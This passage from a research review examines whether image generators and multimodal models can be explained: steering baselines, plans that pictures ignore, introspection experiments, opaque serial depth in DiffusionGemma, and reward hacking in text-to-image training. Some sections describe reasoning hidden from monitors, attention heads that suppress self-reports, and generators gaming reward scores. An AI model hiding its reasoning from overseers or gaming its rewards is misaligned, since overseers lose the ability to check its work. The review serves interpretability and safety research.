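Feature names are also less reliable than they seem. The anime feature matched its name on cartoons but had no visible effect on a picture of a person. Shabalin and colleagues warn that automated naming may focus on a simple property such as colour. Xu and colleagues suggest a more basic reason for mismatches, which is that features are named from the pictures that activate them, while the effect of steering depends on their decoder directions. They cite research on language models that distinguishes features that respond to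 a concept from features that produce it.

### Steering a dog and explaining a dog

Before crediting a feature with an effect, researchers need to know what a random direction of the same strength would do. In Baek and colleagues' experiment on missing objects, a random shift produced nearly half of the improvement. Tinaz and colleagues compared their placement edits with chance, a fair baseline for landing in one of four quarters, but they made no such comparison for their style edits. Xu and colleagues mainly compared their edits with no edit, a rewritten prompt and the reference direction. Since they picked the best of several strengths for each edit, even a random direction might have shown some gain.

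If a feature passes that check, and strengthening "dog" in the top left reliably puts a dog there, then the feature can place a dog. But when a dog appears in a picture nobody steered, something other than that feature may have put it there.

Tinaz and colleagues describe their placement edits as setting the chosen features to zero outside the target quarter, but their formula subtracts a fixed amount of each feature's direction, whether or not the feature was active. If a feature's strength was 0.3, setting it to zero would remove 0.3 of its direction, while the formula removes 1. So the edit can move a dog without showing what the feature contributed before the edit.

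Causal tracing comes closer, because it restores activations from a real run at their original strength. But it shows only that restoring a layer is enough to bring back a style. The style may not have depended on that layer, because when many layers can each restore Van Gogh's brushwork, removing any one might change nothing.

Bohacek, Fel and colleagues (2025) studied unsteered pictures in *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders*, but did not examine the generators' internal features. They trained an autoencoder with 32,000 features on DINOv2, a separate network that analyses images, and compared how strongly each feature appeared in real photographs and in generated pictures with the same captions. Across four generators, concepts such as bird feeders and DVD discs appeared too rarely, while others, such as palm trees, appeared too often.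 From these results, a user whose picture is missing a bird feeder could learn that the model often has this problem, but not what happened in their run.

To explain why a particular image contains a dog, an engineer would find the "dog" features that were active early in the original, unsteered run, then repeat the run with the same prompt and starting noise, subtracting exactly what those features contributed. If the dog disappeared, but stayed when equally strong random directions were removed instead, the features would have helped produce it. If the dog stayed when the features were removed, the cause might lie in other features, in another layer, or in the part of the activations that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct.

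## Written reasoning and self-reports

A unified multimodal model may write a plan before it generates an image, and a user can ask it to explain the image afterwards. This text is easy to read, but experiments are needed to test whether it is accurate and whether the image depends on what the text describes.

### A correct plan and a wrong picture

*UReason* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether pictures follow the plans that models write for them. It used 2,000 prompts, with 400 each on code, arithmetic, spatial layout, changing attributes and lettering. None states directly what to draw. In one, three green apples are on a table, someone moves two into a white bowl, and then one goes back on the table. The model has to work out that the picture needs two apples on the table and one in the bowl.

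The model's text consists of a passage of thoughts, $R_t$, followed by a refined prompt, $R_p$, which describes the finished picture. For a model $M$ and an original prompt $P$, Yang and colleagues compared three ways of producing the image $I$:

- **Prompt only:** $I = M(P)$. The model draws without writing anything.
- **Prompt with reasoning:** $[R_t, R_p, I] = M(P)$. The model writes its thoughts and the refined prompt, then draws with all of the text in view.
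- **Refined prompt alone:** $I = M(R_p)$. The researchers discard the original prompt and the thoughts, and the model draws from its own refined prompt.

They tested eight open models. A vision-language model checked each picture against a fixed criterion, such as the number of apples in each place, and its verdicts matched people's for 92–93% of pictures. These are the results for four of the models on a subset of 500 prompts:

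| Model | Prompt only | Prompt with reasoning | Refined prompt alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bagel | 6.6% | 17.8% | 62.6% |
| UniCoT-v2 | 4.2% | 23.4% | 62.0% |
| T2I-R1 | 4.8% | 5.2% | 24.2% |
| UniMoE2 | 5.0% | 6.8% | 14.4% |

All eight models did best with the refined prompt alone. On the full 2,000 prompts, Bagel scored 64.6% this way, compared with 8.2% and 20.2% in the other two conditions. The advantage was largest for lettering, where Bagel scored 86% with the refined prompt alone and 11% when given all of the text.

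Bad reasoning can't account for most of the wrong pictures. A language model judged that Bagel's text reached the right answer for 93.4% of the prompts. Since only 17.8% of the pictures were right, at least 75.6% of the prompts (93.4 − 17.8) produced a correct plan and a wrong picture. In the apple example, Bagel wrote that two apples should be on the table and one in the bowl, then drew three on the table and one in the bowl.

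Bagel's score rose by 44.8 points when its thoughts and the original prompt were removed and only the refined prompt was left, so the refined prompt was not the only thing shaping the images. A further control isolated the effect of the thoughts by keeping the refined prompt and the format fixed. Bagel scored 62.6% with the refined prompt alone, 21.0% with its own thoughts placed before it, and 16.4% with thoughts it had written for an unrelated prompt.

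### Interference with an honest plan

A milder reading is that Bagel's plan is sound, but the surrounding text interferes with carrying it out. Bagel makes far better images from its refined prompt than from the original, so the plan contains information it can use. The plan is also nearly as good as it could be. When Yang and colleagues replaced it with descriptions that Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote from the answer key and people checked, the score rose only to 69.6%.

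Length alone explains little of the interference. Repeating the refined prompt eight times, which adds length but no new content, lowered the score only to 56.6%. The objects mentioned in the extra text may matter more. One prompt describes a taco whose maker is about to add sour cream when the customer shouts "No dairy!" Bagel's written reasoning correctly states that the taco should have no sour cream, but the picture shows some. In the region with the cream, the word "cream" from that reasoning was among the ten pieces of text that received the most attention.

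As with other attention maps, the strong match may be a result of the cream rather than its cause. A better test would be to delete the word from the thoughts and generate the image again from the same starting noise. The control with unrelated thoughts is also inconclusive. Those thoughts did slightly more damage than Bagel's own, perhaps because they introduced objects from another scene.

If the milder reading is right, a refined prompt can be useful even when it doesn't explain the picture. A user who pastes it into a new session, without the thoughts, has a much better chance of getting the right picture. Some developers instead carry out each step of a plan as a separate image edit.

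### When the picture does follow the text

Written reasoning did much better in *UniSandbox*, a set of short puzzles from *Does Understanding Inform Generation in Unified Multimodal Models?* (Niu, Jin and colleagues, 2025). Some puzzles ask for a calculated number of objects, such as 3 − 2 erasers. Others define a chain of symbols, for example that A stands for 1 and 1 stands for a cat, and ask for the animal that A represents. The chain puzzles come in pairs with the same rules but different answers, and a model scores only if it gets both right.

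Bagel averaged 0.028 without written reasoning and 0.508 with it. On the easiest chain puzzles, it never solved a pair without written reasoning but scored 0.75 with it, which is good evidence that the writing affected the pictures. The result is compatible with *UReason*, where reasoning also helped Bagel, though much less. The puzzles ask for simple pictures, with fewer than seven objects in the counting tasks, so the surrounding text probably has less to disrupt.

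An engineer could edit a sentence in the reasoning to test whether it affects the picture. If changing "A is a cat" to "A is a dog" produced a dog, that would show the sentence had a causal effect on that picture.

A model can also learn to solve puzzles without written reasoning. Niu and colleagues had Bagel solve puzzles with written reasoning and kept the pictures that Bagel itself judged correct. They then retrained it on the prompts and those pictures, without the reasoning. Its score on one-step sums when it wrote nothing rose from 0.07 to 0.29. Training directly on the harder chain puzzles failed because the model learned to always draw the same one of the two possible objects. Starting with easy puzzles and moving to harder ones worked better.

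After such training, the model may produce a correct picture without writing a plan first. Even when it does write one, the picture might have been the same without it, so a correct plan followed by a correct picture is no longer good evidence that the picture depended on the plan.

Written reasoning can also lag behind the model's computation. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found that on easy questions they could read a language model's final answer from its activations well before the written reasoning revealed it. On hard questions, the answer in the activations and the written reasoning developed more closely together.

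### Knowing something and drawing it

A model may answer questions about an object well, yet fail to use that knowledge when it draws the object. *GIR-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 300 real animals, plants and places. The models answered questions about photographs of them and drew them from descriptions that left out the name. For the bull sculpture near New York's stock exchange, for example, one prompt gives the sculptor, date and meaning.

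Bagel answered 93.7% of the questions correctly, but its drawings had an average similarity of only 0.295 to reference photographs, or 0.341 with written reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-Image-1 had the highest similarity, at 0.689. Accuracy and image similarity are on different scales, so subtracting one from the other wouldn't measure the gap.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) made a fairer comparison in *Quantifying the Gap between Understanding and Generation within Unified Multimodal Models*. They asked each question twice, once for an answer in words and once for a picture, and marked both right or wrong. On reasoning questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image was right 61.3% of the time in words, 30.5% in pictures and 12.8% in both. If success in words had no bearing on success in pictures, the model would get both right about 18.7% of the time (0.613 × 0.305). On these figures, a correct answer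 in words didn't make a correct picture more likely.

GPT-Image-1 scored 73.0% in words, 56.1% in pictures and 51.0% in both. The 51.0% is higher than the 41% expected if success in words and success in pictures were independent. But in the paper's illustrated examples, the words come from a separate model, GPT-5 mini, so the comparison may be between two models rather than two abilities of one model.

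Niu and colleagues found a similar gap when they taught the language part of several models facts about invented characters. The models mostly failed to use these facts when generating pictures, but writing the facts out first helped substantially. So a model's accurate answer about an animal is poor evidence that the same knowledge shaped its drawing of that animal.

Some closed generators now reason before they produce a picture, but any thinking text they display may not explain the result. According to Yang and colleagues, Google's documentation for Nano Banana describes a compulsory reasoning phase, a draft picture, more reasoning and then the final picture. The developer interface doesn't expose the full reasoning, and Google doesn't disclose whether one model or several modules carry out these steps.

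Outsiders therefore can't repeat the comparison that exposed the gap in Bagel, which requires removing the thoughts while keeping the plan. Copying a displayed plan into a new prompt wouldn't be equivalent, because the system would reason again before drawing. As a result, users can't tell how much the displayed text determined the picture.

### Asking a model about itself

A user can also ask the model to explain a picture after it is finished. The model can give a sensible answer just by examining the prompt and the picture. It might point out that the table is crowded and the lemon is missing, but a person who had no part in making the picture could do the same. A self-report adds information only if it draws on internal states that an onlooker can't see.

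Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets out four criteria for this kind of introspection:

- **Accuracy:** the model's description of its internal state is correct.
- **Grounding:** the description depends causally on the state, so a different state would have led to a different description.
- **Internality:** this influence runs inside the model, not through output that the model can read back. An explanation based on looking at the finished picture fails here.
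- **Metacognitive representation:** the model internally represents the fact that it is in this state, and the report comes from that representation. A model that writes "lemon" just because its lemon activations are strong has only turned the state into a word.

A self-report explains a picture only if it is grounded in an internal state and that state is causally relevant, meaning that it affected the picture. A grounded report could accurately describe a state that had no effect on whether the lemon appeared.

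### Planting a concept and asking about it

To check a self-report, researchers need to know what is in the model's internal state, so Lindsey planted known concepts in language models. For example, to find a direction for "bread", Lindsey recorded the model's activations for the prompt "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activations for other words. Lindsey then added that direction to the model's activations while asking the model whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about.

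Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the injected concept in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials with no injection, it never reported an injected thought. An answer counted only if the model reported the detection before it mentioned the concept, so it couldn't have inferred the concept from its own output. Adding the same concept directions during unrelated yes-or-no questions didn't make "yes" more common, which rules out a general push towards agreement.

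In one failed trial, Lindsey planted the concept "ocean". The model denied detecting anything, then added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The concept had influenced the model's words, but the model did not recognise it as planted. Lindsey acknowledges that the experiments give only indirect evidence of metacognitive representation, and that the model may invent any details it gives beyond detecting and naming the concept.

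Another of Lindsey's experiments is more like asking an image generator whether it meant to draw something. Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into Claude's reply and asked about it. Claude normally called the word an accident, but accepted it as intentional when Lindsey also added a direction representing the word to Claude's activations from before the word appeared. Claude's answer depended on its earlier internal state, as grounding requires, but was still wrong because Lindsey had written the word.

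### Noticing that something is unusual

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that a model could pass the planting test just by detecting that something is unusual. They set two conditions for introspection. The report must use information that the input alone doesn't provide (privileged access), and the model must represent its own representations instead of only using them (second-order computation). A simple program that printed "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceeded some size might report accurately, but it wouldn't meet the second condition.

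To separate introspection from noticing an anomaly, Singh and colleagues added trials in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept but did not alter its activations. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B reproduced Lindsey's basic result, but they also often reported a planted thought when only the prompt had changed. When the models were given a separate answer option for a manipulated prompt, Llama performed near chance, and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

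Singh and colleagues couldn't run this test on the Claude model that Lindsey used. They conclude that the evidence so far doesn't establish introspection in language models, but they don't rule it out. An image model that could report only that something was unusual would give a warning, much as trajectory variance does.

They also re-examined experiments in which models predict labels that researchers compute from the models' own activations. Simple classifiers that saw only the input did as well as the models, so success on those tasks doesn't require access to internal states.

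In August 2026, Ferrara reported a more negative result in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*. Ferrara altered attention heads, features and other activations in eight open language models with up to 15 billion parameters, then asked the models whether anything had changed. Sham trials, with no alteration, measured how often a model would say yes anyway. Over the 11,216 pairs in the main experiment, the AUC was 0.5007, which is chance.

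Yet the untrained models' activations contained information about the changes that their answers left out. In two of the models, a simple classifier that read the activations identified altered runs with accuracies of 75.0% and 95.8%. A model specially trained to report such changes did so almost perfectly. In another case, a model gave the same yes-or-no answer every time but stated lower confidence after a real change.

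Zou, Sun and colleagues found a route from language models' internal states to their answers (*A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, September 2026). They planted a concept at one of ten positions in the input and asked the model to name the position or answer "none". Three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters named the right position 44% to 66% of the time on average, compared with 10% by guessing. The models also named a position in 11% to 37% of trials without a planted concept.

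Zou and colleagues chose the layer and strength that had worked best in earlier trials and kept the 300 concepts that the models located most accurately, which made success more likely. This selection, along with the different question, may explain part of the difference from Ferrara's result.

Two small groups of attention heads influenced the reports. Replacing the outputs of 32 "gate" heads with those from an unaltered run made the model answer "none" more often, even though the concept was still planted. One or two "router" heads in a later layer helped select the position the model named, and redirecting their attention often changed it. An engineer can therefore suppress a report or make it inaccurate without removing the state it describes.

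### What this means for image generators

All of these introspection experiments concern language models, and none asked a model about the states that produce a picture. The results may not carry over to image generators, some of which, such as FLUX.1-dev, don't write sentences at all. A language model can use internal values kept from earlier words as it writes, but a diffusion model normally keeps no such record of its denoising steps, so a sentence written afterwards may have no access to what happened at step 10.

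Engineers could adapt the planting experiment to a unified multimodal model. They could strengthen a "lemon" direction during some of the denoising steps, hide the finished picture from the model, and ask it whether anything had pushed the picture towards a lemon. Unaltered runs would show how often the model answers yes anyway. Following Singh and colleagues, they should also include runs in which the prompt, not an internal change, pushes the picture towards a lemon. If the model could distinguish all three kinds of run, it would be doing more than describing the picture or detecting an anomaly.

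### Translating internal activity into text

Researchers can use a separate tool to translate a model's activations into words instead of asking the model. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version of the Jacobian lens, one such tool for language models. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output value changes when each input value changes slightly. The lens averages these tables over many positions in text to get one fixed conversion per layer, which turns activations into a readout of the concepts they represent.

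Some positions give noisy tables that spoil the average. The newer version therefore groups similar activations, fits a separate conversion to each group, and combines the conversions, mostly discarding the groups with poor readouts. In Ayonrinde and Lindsey's tests, the newer version more reliably found the intermediate concepts that a model used in its reasoning.

Such tools matter more if written reasoning becomes less informative. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Anthropic's interpretability team has found it difficult to fully explain a model's mechanisms, but translating internal activity into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools in production, although the team doesn't yet consider them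 reliable enough to be a primary defence.

*Follow the Flow* obtained descriptions from an image generator's text encoder, which are a similar kind of translation. When an item was missing from an image, the descriptions helped to show whether the encoder or the diffusion model had lost it. They did not show whether changing the encoder's vectors would bring the item back.

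## Why added components can make a generator harder to understand

Developers keep adding parts to generators, such as a second text encoder, a language model that rewrites the prompt, or a monitor that stops bad runs. Some additions make a generation easier to follow, for example a layout that the model has to produce before it draws. Others make it harder, in four ways:

- The computation between one readable state and the next gets longer.
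- New connections inside the network break tools made for older designs.
- A monitor adds judgments that nobody has explained, and its signal can lose its meaning once someone trains or steers the generator to satisfy it.
- A prompt rewriter replaces the user's prompt with one the user may never see.

### Measuring the unreadable stretch

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, proposed measuring a model's opaque serial depth, the length of the longest chain of computation it can carry out without passing through a state that people can interpret. They break the network into simple operations on one or two numbers and count the operations along that chain. Operations that can run in parallel count only once.

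The smallest example is a network with one input, two layers of four neurons and one output. The first layer takes 2 operations, since it multiplies the input by a weight and applies ReLU. The second layer takes 4, since it multiplies (1), adds four products (2, because the additions can run in pairs) and applies ReLU (1). The output takes 3, since it multiplies (1) and adds (2). The depth is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9.

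Suppose someone feeds the output back in as input and runs the network ten times, much as a diffusion model repeats its denoising step. The opaque serial depth is still 9 if people can read every intermediate output, but it is 90 if they can't, even though the network and the arithmetic are the same.

The result therefore depends heavily on which states count as readable, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues admit that there is no clean definition. They suggest counting a state as readable if people can use it to answer questions about the model's reasoning, or if training shaped it to imitate human writing or to look good to people.

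### DiffusionGemma

The choice matters a great deal for DiffusionGemma, a text diffusion model from Google DeepMind. Its network is adapted from an ordinary language model, Gemma 4 26B A4B, but it works on a block of 256 tokens (words or pieces of words) at once. The block starts as random tokens, and each denoising step does three things:

1. The network estimates a probability for every possible token in every position.
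2. The sampler draws a token for each position, keeps the ones where the estimate is most certain, and replaces the rest with random tokens.
3. The model passes an extra vector for each position to the next step, $s = \sum_v p(v)\,w_v$, where $p(v)$ is the probability of token $v$ and $w_v$ is the vector that represents it.

If one position has a 60% chance of "Lyon" and a 40% chance of "Paris", the text can show only one of them. The extra vector blends both, so the next step can use an alternative that a reader of the text can't see.

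Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, studied whether this channel makes the model's reasoning less transparent. They distinguish variable transparency, which means that people can understand snapshots of the model's state, from algorithmic transparency, which means that people can use the snapshots to reconstruct how the model reached its output. They started with the snapshots, and computed the opaque serial depth with and without the assumption that people can read what passes between steps:

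| Model | Opaque serial depth (upper bound) | Ratio to Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | 21,235 | 1 |
| DiffusionGemma, state between steps readable | 23,571 | 23,571 / 21,235 = 1.1 |
| DiffusionGemma, state between steps unreadable | 608,016 | 608,016 / 21,235 = 28.6 |

The largest figure assumes the worst case of 48 denoising steps, but DiffusionGemma usually stops after 12 to 16. On these figures, each step after the first adds 12,435 to the depth, so a usual run would reach about 160,000 to 210,000, or 8 to 10 times the depth of Gemma 4.

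To check whether the lower figure is the fair one, Engels and colleagues restricted what the extra vectors could carry. At each position, they kept the probabilities of the few most likely tokens and set all the others to the same value, which erased any information in them. When they kept only the eight most likely tokens, or only those with a probability above 3%, the model did as well on coding, mathematics and science tests as it did without the restriction.

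Engels and colleagues then examined the surviving tokens, using 800 prompts from real users. Even in the first steps, more than 85% of the tokens kept by the 3% threshold matched a token in the final text within ten positions, or were close in meaning to one. The lists of eight contained many unrelated tokens late in the run, when a single token had nearly all the probability. These unrelated tokens are probably noise, but the researchers say they can't rule out that some carry hidden reasoning.

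This is good evidence of variable transparency, since the model evidently needs only a short list of candidate words. But the evidence is about averages, and nobody has yet searched for particular problems on which the restricted model fails.

Engels and colleagues also tested monitorability, which is how well a monitor can infer facts about a model's behaviour by reading its output. In some tests, they altered the prompt in a way that changed the model's behaviour and checked whether the monitor could infer the change from the response. In others, every correct solution had to use one of a few known approaches, such as a named theorem, and the monitor had to find evidence of one. DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4 were about equally monitorable. This result slightly favours DiffusionGemma, because it writes shorter reasoning, which is generally harder to monitor.

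But the responses in these tests ran over many blocks, and DiffusionGemma writes its blocks one after another, as an ordinary language model writes words. The tests therefore provide little evidence about what the model could do unnoticed within a single block.

### Reasoning that disappears from the text

Some of what happens inside a block is easy to follow. When Engels and colleagues asked for a two-sentence explanation of photosynthesis, the model's first step gave every position beyond the 55th a near-certain probability of being empty. The finished answer had 50 tokens. A user could tell from these probabilities roughly how long the answer would be before any of its words were final.

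Other parts are harder to understand. One prompt asked how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800, with the answer before the reasoning. At step 3, the model's predictions were a roughly equal mixture of two sentences, one with a single-digit answer and one with a two-digit answer, most likely 12. The extra digit shifted every later word by one position. By step 4, the model had settled on the single-digit version, with the answer 9. Over the next three steps, it filled in the reasoning, and the answer changed to 8, which is correct (21² to 28²).

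The intermediate steps suggest that the model reasoned before it reached the answer, though someone who read only the finished text might suspect that it had guessed the answer and justified it afterwards.

Engels and colleagues call the mixture of two sentences "sequence smearing". Readable snapshots may not be enough when this happens, because a snapshot lists the likely words at each position but not which of them belong together. If two candidate sentences differ at all ten positions, the lists allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, only two of which are the candidate sentences. So far, Engels and colleagues have found smearing only where the alternatives differed in spacing, and have found no convincing case involving two sentences with different meanings.

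In one example, DiffusionGemma had to continue a sequence in which each number depends on earlier ones, as in the Fibonacci sequence, and write "Gold" in place of any 3 in the units digit. The Fibonacci numbers 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 would become 1, 2, Gold, 5, 8. The 3 can't appear in the answer, but the model needs it to calculate the 5 and the 8. When the model succeeded, it often wrote the 3 first, kept it until the later numbers stopped changing, and then replaced it with "Gold".

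A monitor given only the finished text would miss a step of the calculation. Engels and colleagues describe the 3 as causally necessary, but their evidence is the order in which the tokens appeared. A direct test would replace the 3 with a different number, such as 4, at an intermediate step and check whether the later numbers changed to match.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues had warned of this limit. They wrote that a readable state, which is a snapshot of part of the computation, "would be far from an explanation of the algorithm involved". An ordinary language model's written reasoning often lays out the algorithm, because the model learned from people who explained their thinking step by step. A text diffusion model could lose this property even if its opaque serial depth stayed low.

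### A stricter standard

Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, disagree that DiffusionGemma's low figure is the one to report. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) count a state as readable only if training first taught the model to produce human-understandable material there, and nobody has since added new kinds of output or altered the model to treat the output as a different kind of data. DiffusionGemma's blended vectors don't meet all three conditions, so the model counts as deep. LLaDA and Dream carry only tokens from one step to the next, so they count as shallow.

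Sheffield and colleagues think reading such vectors after the fact is unlikely to fully replace written reasoning, and they expect it to work less well in larger models. The DiffusionGemma results cover only one model of one size, so they don't settle this.

The strict standard is practical because a developer can apply it before training a model. However, it does not test whether people can understand the output, so reasoning that has turned into gibberish still counts as readable if it consists of ordinary tokens.

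Sheffield and colleagues would classify many image diffusion models as shallow, because each denoising step is short and is trained to predict ordinary images. But the clean image predicted at an early step is blurry, so a user may learn very little from a state that meets this standard.

Passing hidden vectors along with the noisy image, as DiffusionGemma does with text, would increase the depth of an image model. So would training the model by sending gradients back through its intermediate images. After that training, a patch that looks like sky might stand for something else.

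### Tools that no longer fit

Added components can make a generator harder to understand by lengthening its hidden computation, which is a property of the model itself. A new design can also leave people knowing less only because their tools were built for the old one.

For example, causal tracing failed to find a single controlling location in the text encoders of Stable Diffusion XL and DeepFloyd. Basu and colleagues concluded that such a location arises only when a CLIP text encoder is used alone. Retraining seems to matter less than design. OpenJourney, a version of Stable Diffusion retrained on pictures from Midjourney, kept nearly the same controlling layers in its U-Net as version 1.5.

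Joint attention makes it harder to edit an image by copying attention maps. In a U-Net, an editing method can copy the cross-attention maps from one run into another. A transformer such as FLUX instead has one large table of attention weights among all the image patches and words. Shin, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Multimodal Diffusion Transformers for Enhanced Prompt-based Image Editing*, found that copying the whole table also copies the weights between words. The model then applies weights computed for the old prompt to the words of the new one, and the picture can change in unwanted ways. Copying only the queries and keys of the image patches, for about the first fifth of the steps, avoids the problem.

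Reading the attention weights has also become slower, because fast attention routines don't return the full set. Getting them requires a slower calculation, which raised the time for one picture in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium from 7.1 to 20.5 seconds. Shin and colleagues avoided most of the slowdown by reading only five layers.

Researchers have rebuilt other tools too. ConceptAttention, which Helbling and colleagues designed for joint attention, is one. Zarei, Basu and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*, made another, which ranks a transformer's layers by how much a word contributes to the image:

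$$c_{ij} = \left\|\sum_{h} A^{h}_{ij}\,v^{h}_{j}\,W^{h}\right\|$$

Here $A^{h}_{ij}$ is the attention weight of image patch $i$ on word $j$ in head $h$, $v^{h}_{j}$ is the word's value vector, and $W^{h}$ is the matrix that converts the head's result into its output. A word with a large weight but a tiny value vector gets a low score, which corrects one of the main faults of plain attention maps.

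Zarei and colleagues then tested the ranking by changing the prompt given to the top-ranked layers. For example, when the prompt was "the Batman walking through a desert", those layers received "a character walking through a desert" instead. In PixArt-α, changing the prompt in four layers removed the recognisable style of about 80% of the artists tested, though Van Gogh's took around 12. The method also worked on FLUX and SANA, but the important layers differed between models, with knowledge concentrated in fewer layers in SANA than in PixArt-α.

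So when a new design breaks an explanation tool, the problem is often temporary. Shin and colleagues found that joint attention matches words to parts of the picture better than Stable Diffusion XL's cross-attention does. But someone has to adapt the tools to each new design, and until then users of the newest models have the fewest working ways to explain what they generate.

### Better pictures, worse maps

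Training an existing component, like adding a new one, can make a generator harder to understand. In *Trade-Offs in Fine-Tuned Diffusion Models between Accuracy and Interpretability*, Dombrowski, Reynaud and colleagues (2024) adapted Stable Diffusion 2 to generate chest X-rays from radiologists' reports, using about 163,000 training images. They trained the text encoder along with the rest of the model in one version and left it unchanged in the other.

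One study measured interpretability by comparing the attention map for a disease's name with boxes that marked the disease on real X-rays.

| Measure | Trained encoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|
| FID (lower is better) | 61.9 | 75.5 |
| FID from a network trained on X-rays | 7.7 | 10.1 |
| Localization AUC (0.5 is chance) | 0.54 | 0.79 |
| Brightest point of the map falls inside the box | 10% | 45% |
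| AUC of a disease classifier on the generated X-rays | 0.773 | 0.771 |

Training the encoder made the images more realistic by both FID measures, but left the maps little better than chance. As the last row shows, a separate classifier recognised the diseases about equally well in both sets of images, and did better on the frozen version's images for six of the eight diseases. Training may therefore have mainly improved general realism rather than the depiction of the disease the report describes.

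Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that the trained version has lost its interpretability completely, but one of their results suggests that some of it has moved to the marker that ends the text. They also measured how much brighter each map was inside the box than outside. With the trained encoder, the disease words averaged 0.13, while the end marker scored 0.68, close to its 0.72 in the frozen version. The trained encoder had apparently gathered the location of the disease into the end marker, much as Kim and No found that the padding after a memorized prompt carried most of the prompt's effect. A tool that reads the disease word misses this. Reading the end marker instead is only a partial solution, because a report can describe several regions and the marker can't separate them.

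The trade-off doesn't always occur. When Dombrowski and colleagues trained on everyday photographs for 150,000 steps, the frozen version had both a better FID (19.4 against 25.0) and a better localization AUC (0.915 against 0.901). The trade-off appeared when the new images and vocabulary were far from the model's earlier training data.

### Whether size is to blame

Newer generators are also much larger, so it is natural to suspect that size itself makes them opaque. For opaque serial depth, the answer is mostly no. Sheffield and colleagues estimate the depth of a standard transformer as

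$$L\,\left(4\lceil\log_2 d\rceil + \lceil\log_2 S\rceil + 17\right)$$

where $L$ is the number of layers, $d$ the width of each layer and $S$ the length of the text. With 40 layers, a width of 4,096 and a text of 131,072 tokens, this gives 40 × (48 + 17 + 17) = 3,280. Doubling the width adds only 160, or about 5%. Running the whole network twice before each word doubles the depth without adding a single parameter.

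It is less clear whether each part of a larger model is harder to understand. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested this on nine networks that recognise images. Participants saw pictures that strongly or weakly activated one unit of a network, then had to pick which of two new pictures would activate it more. Across more than 130,000 responses covering 767 units, participants did no better with larger models or models trained on more data. With natural pictures as examples, they were right about 80% of the time for every model, compared with 50% for guessing.

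Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) later found a flaw in this test, which they describe in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*. They replaced the strongly activating examples with uninformative ones, which should have left participants guessing. Participants still scored 60.0% on one network and 53.6% on another, because they could use the weakly activating examples to rule out the wrong answer. Correcting for this reversed the order of the two networks.

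Colin and colleagues asked people to click where a feature would appear in a new picture, or to describe it in words. Of two networks trained on labelled images, the larger scored 86 for clicking and the smaller 80.3, so the larger size didn't lower the score. Four general-purpose networks similar in size to the larger one scored between 71 and 79.7. Training seems to have mattered more than size, and the networks' performance on other tasks didn't predict their scores. People were most confident when describing features of DINOv2, which had the lowest clicking score. This is a reason for caution about named concepts from DINOv2, which Bohacek and colleagues used to look for blind spots in image generators.

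These networks all recognise pictures rather than generate them. The closest evidence for generators comes from Shin and colleagues, who compared diffusion transformers with 2 to 12 billion parameters. In the larger ones, the attention maps still highlighted the right places but contained more noise, and blurring the maps made them more accurate. The models also differ in design, so size may not be the only reason for the extra noise.

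### Scores that stop meaning what they did

A monitor such as HEaD+ adds a second network whose outputs also need explaining. A bigger problem arises when developers train the generator to raise a score, as they often do with reward models, which rate pictures for their appeal or their match with the prompt. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes reward hacking as optimizing an imperfect score in a way that makes the result worse by the standard the score was meant to represent. According to *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026), scores can rise while people judge the pictures to be worse. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), mentions generators that ignore complex instructions, or that cover a picture in gigantic lettering to score well on a reward for rendering text.

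Training a generator to raise a score can make the score misleading, even if the scorer doesn't change. Suppose a scorer gives 1 point for a recognisable lemon and, through a quirk of its training, 0.5 for each patch of sharp lettering. The original generator never draws lettering unless asked, so a score of 1 reliably indicates a lemon. Training then rewards high scores, and the generator starts to produce pictures with three patches of lettering and no lemon, which score 1.5. A user who still takes a high score to mean that the picture contains a lemon will be wrong about these pictures.

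*Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) reports that some reward models encourage garbled text that nobody requested. It adds a check for such text in each picture. Other checks compare the picture with one that the original model makes from the same prompt, to catch faults that show up only as a gradual drift. These checks can close known loopholes, but each adds another judgment to the final score.

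Steering during a run raises the same concern. Once Attend-and-Excite has increased the attention to "frog", high attention is weaker evidence that the image contains a frog. Some signals can still track quality when they are used for steering. When Sobieski and colleagues steered runs towards a lower local intrinsic dimension, the model produced fewer malformed hands. But they had to examine the hands to know this, because the score alone couldn't have shown it.

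### The prompt the model received

Some systems have a language model expand or rewrite the user's prompt before the generator starts. If the user doesn't see the new prompt, every explanation that refers to "the prompt" becomes ambiguous, because it could mean either version. The argument that this step hides information is based more on how such systems work than on experiments.

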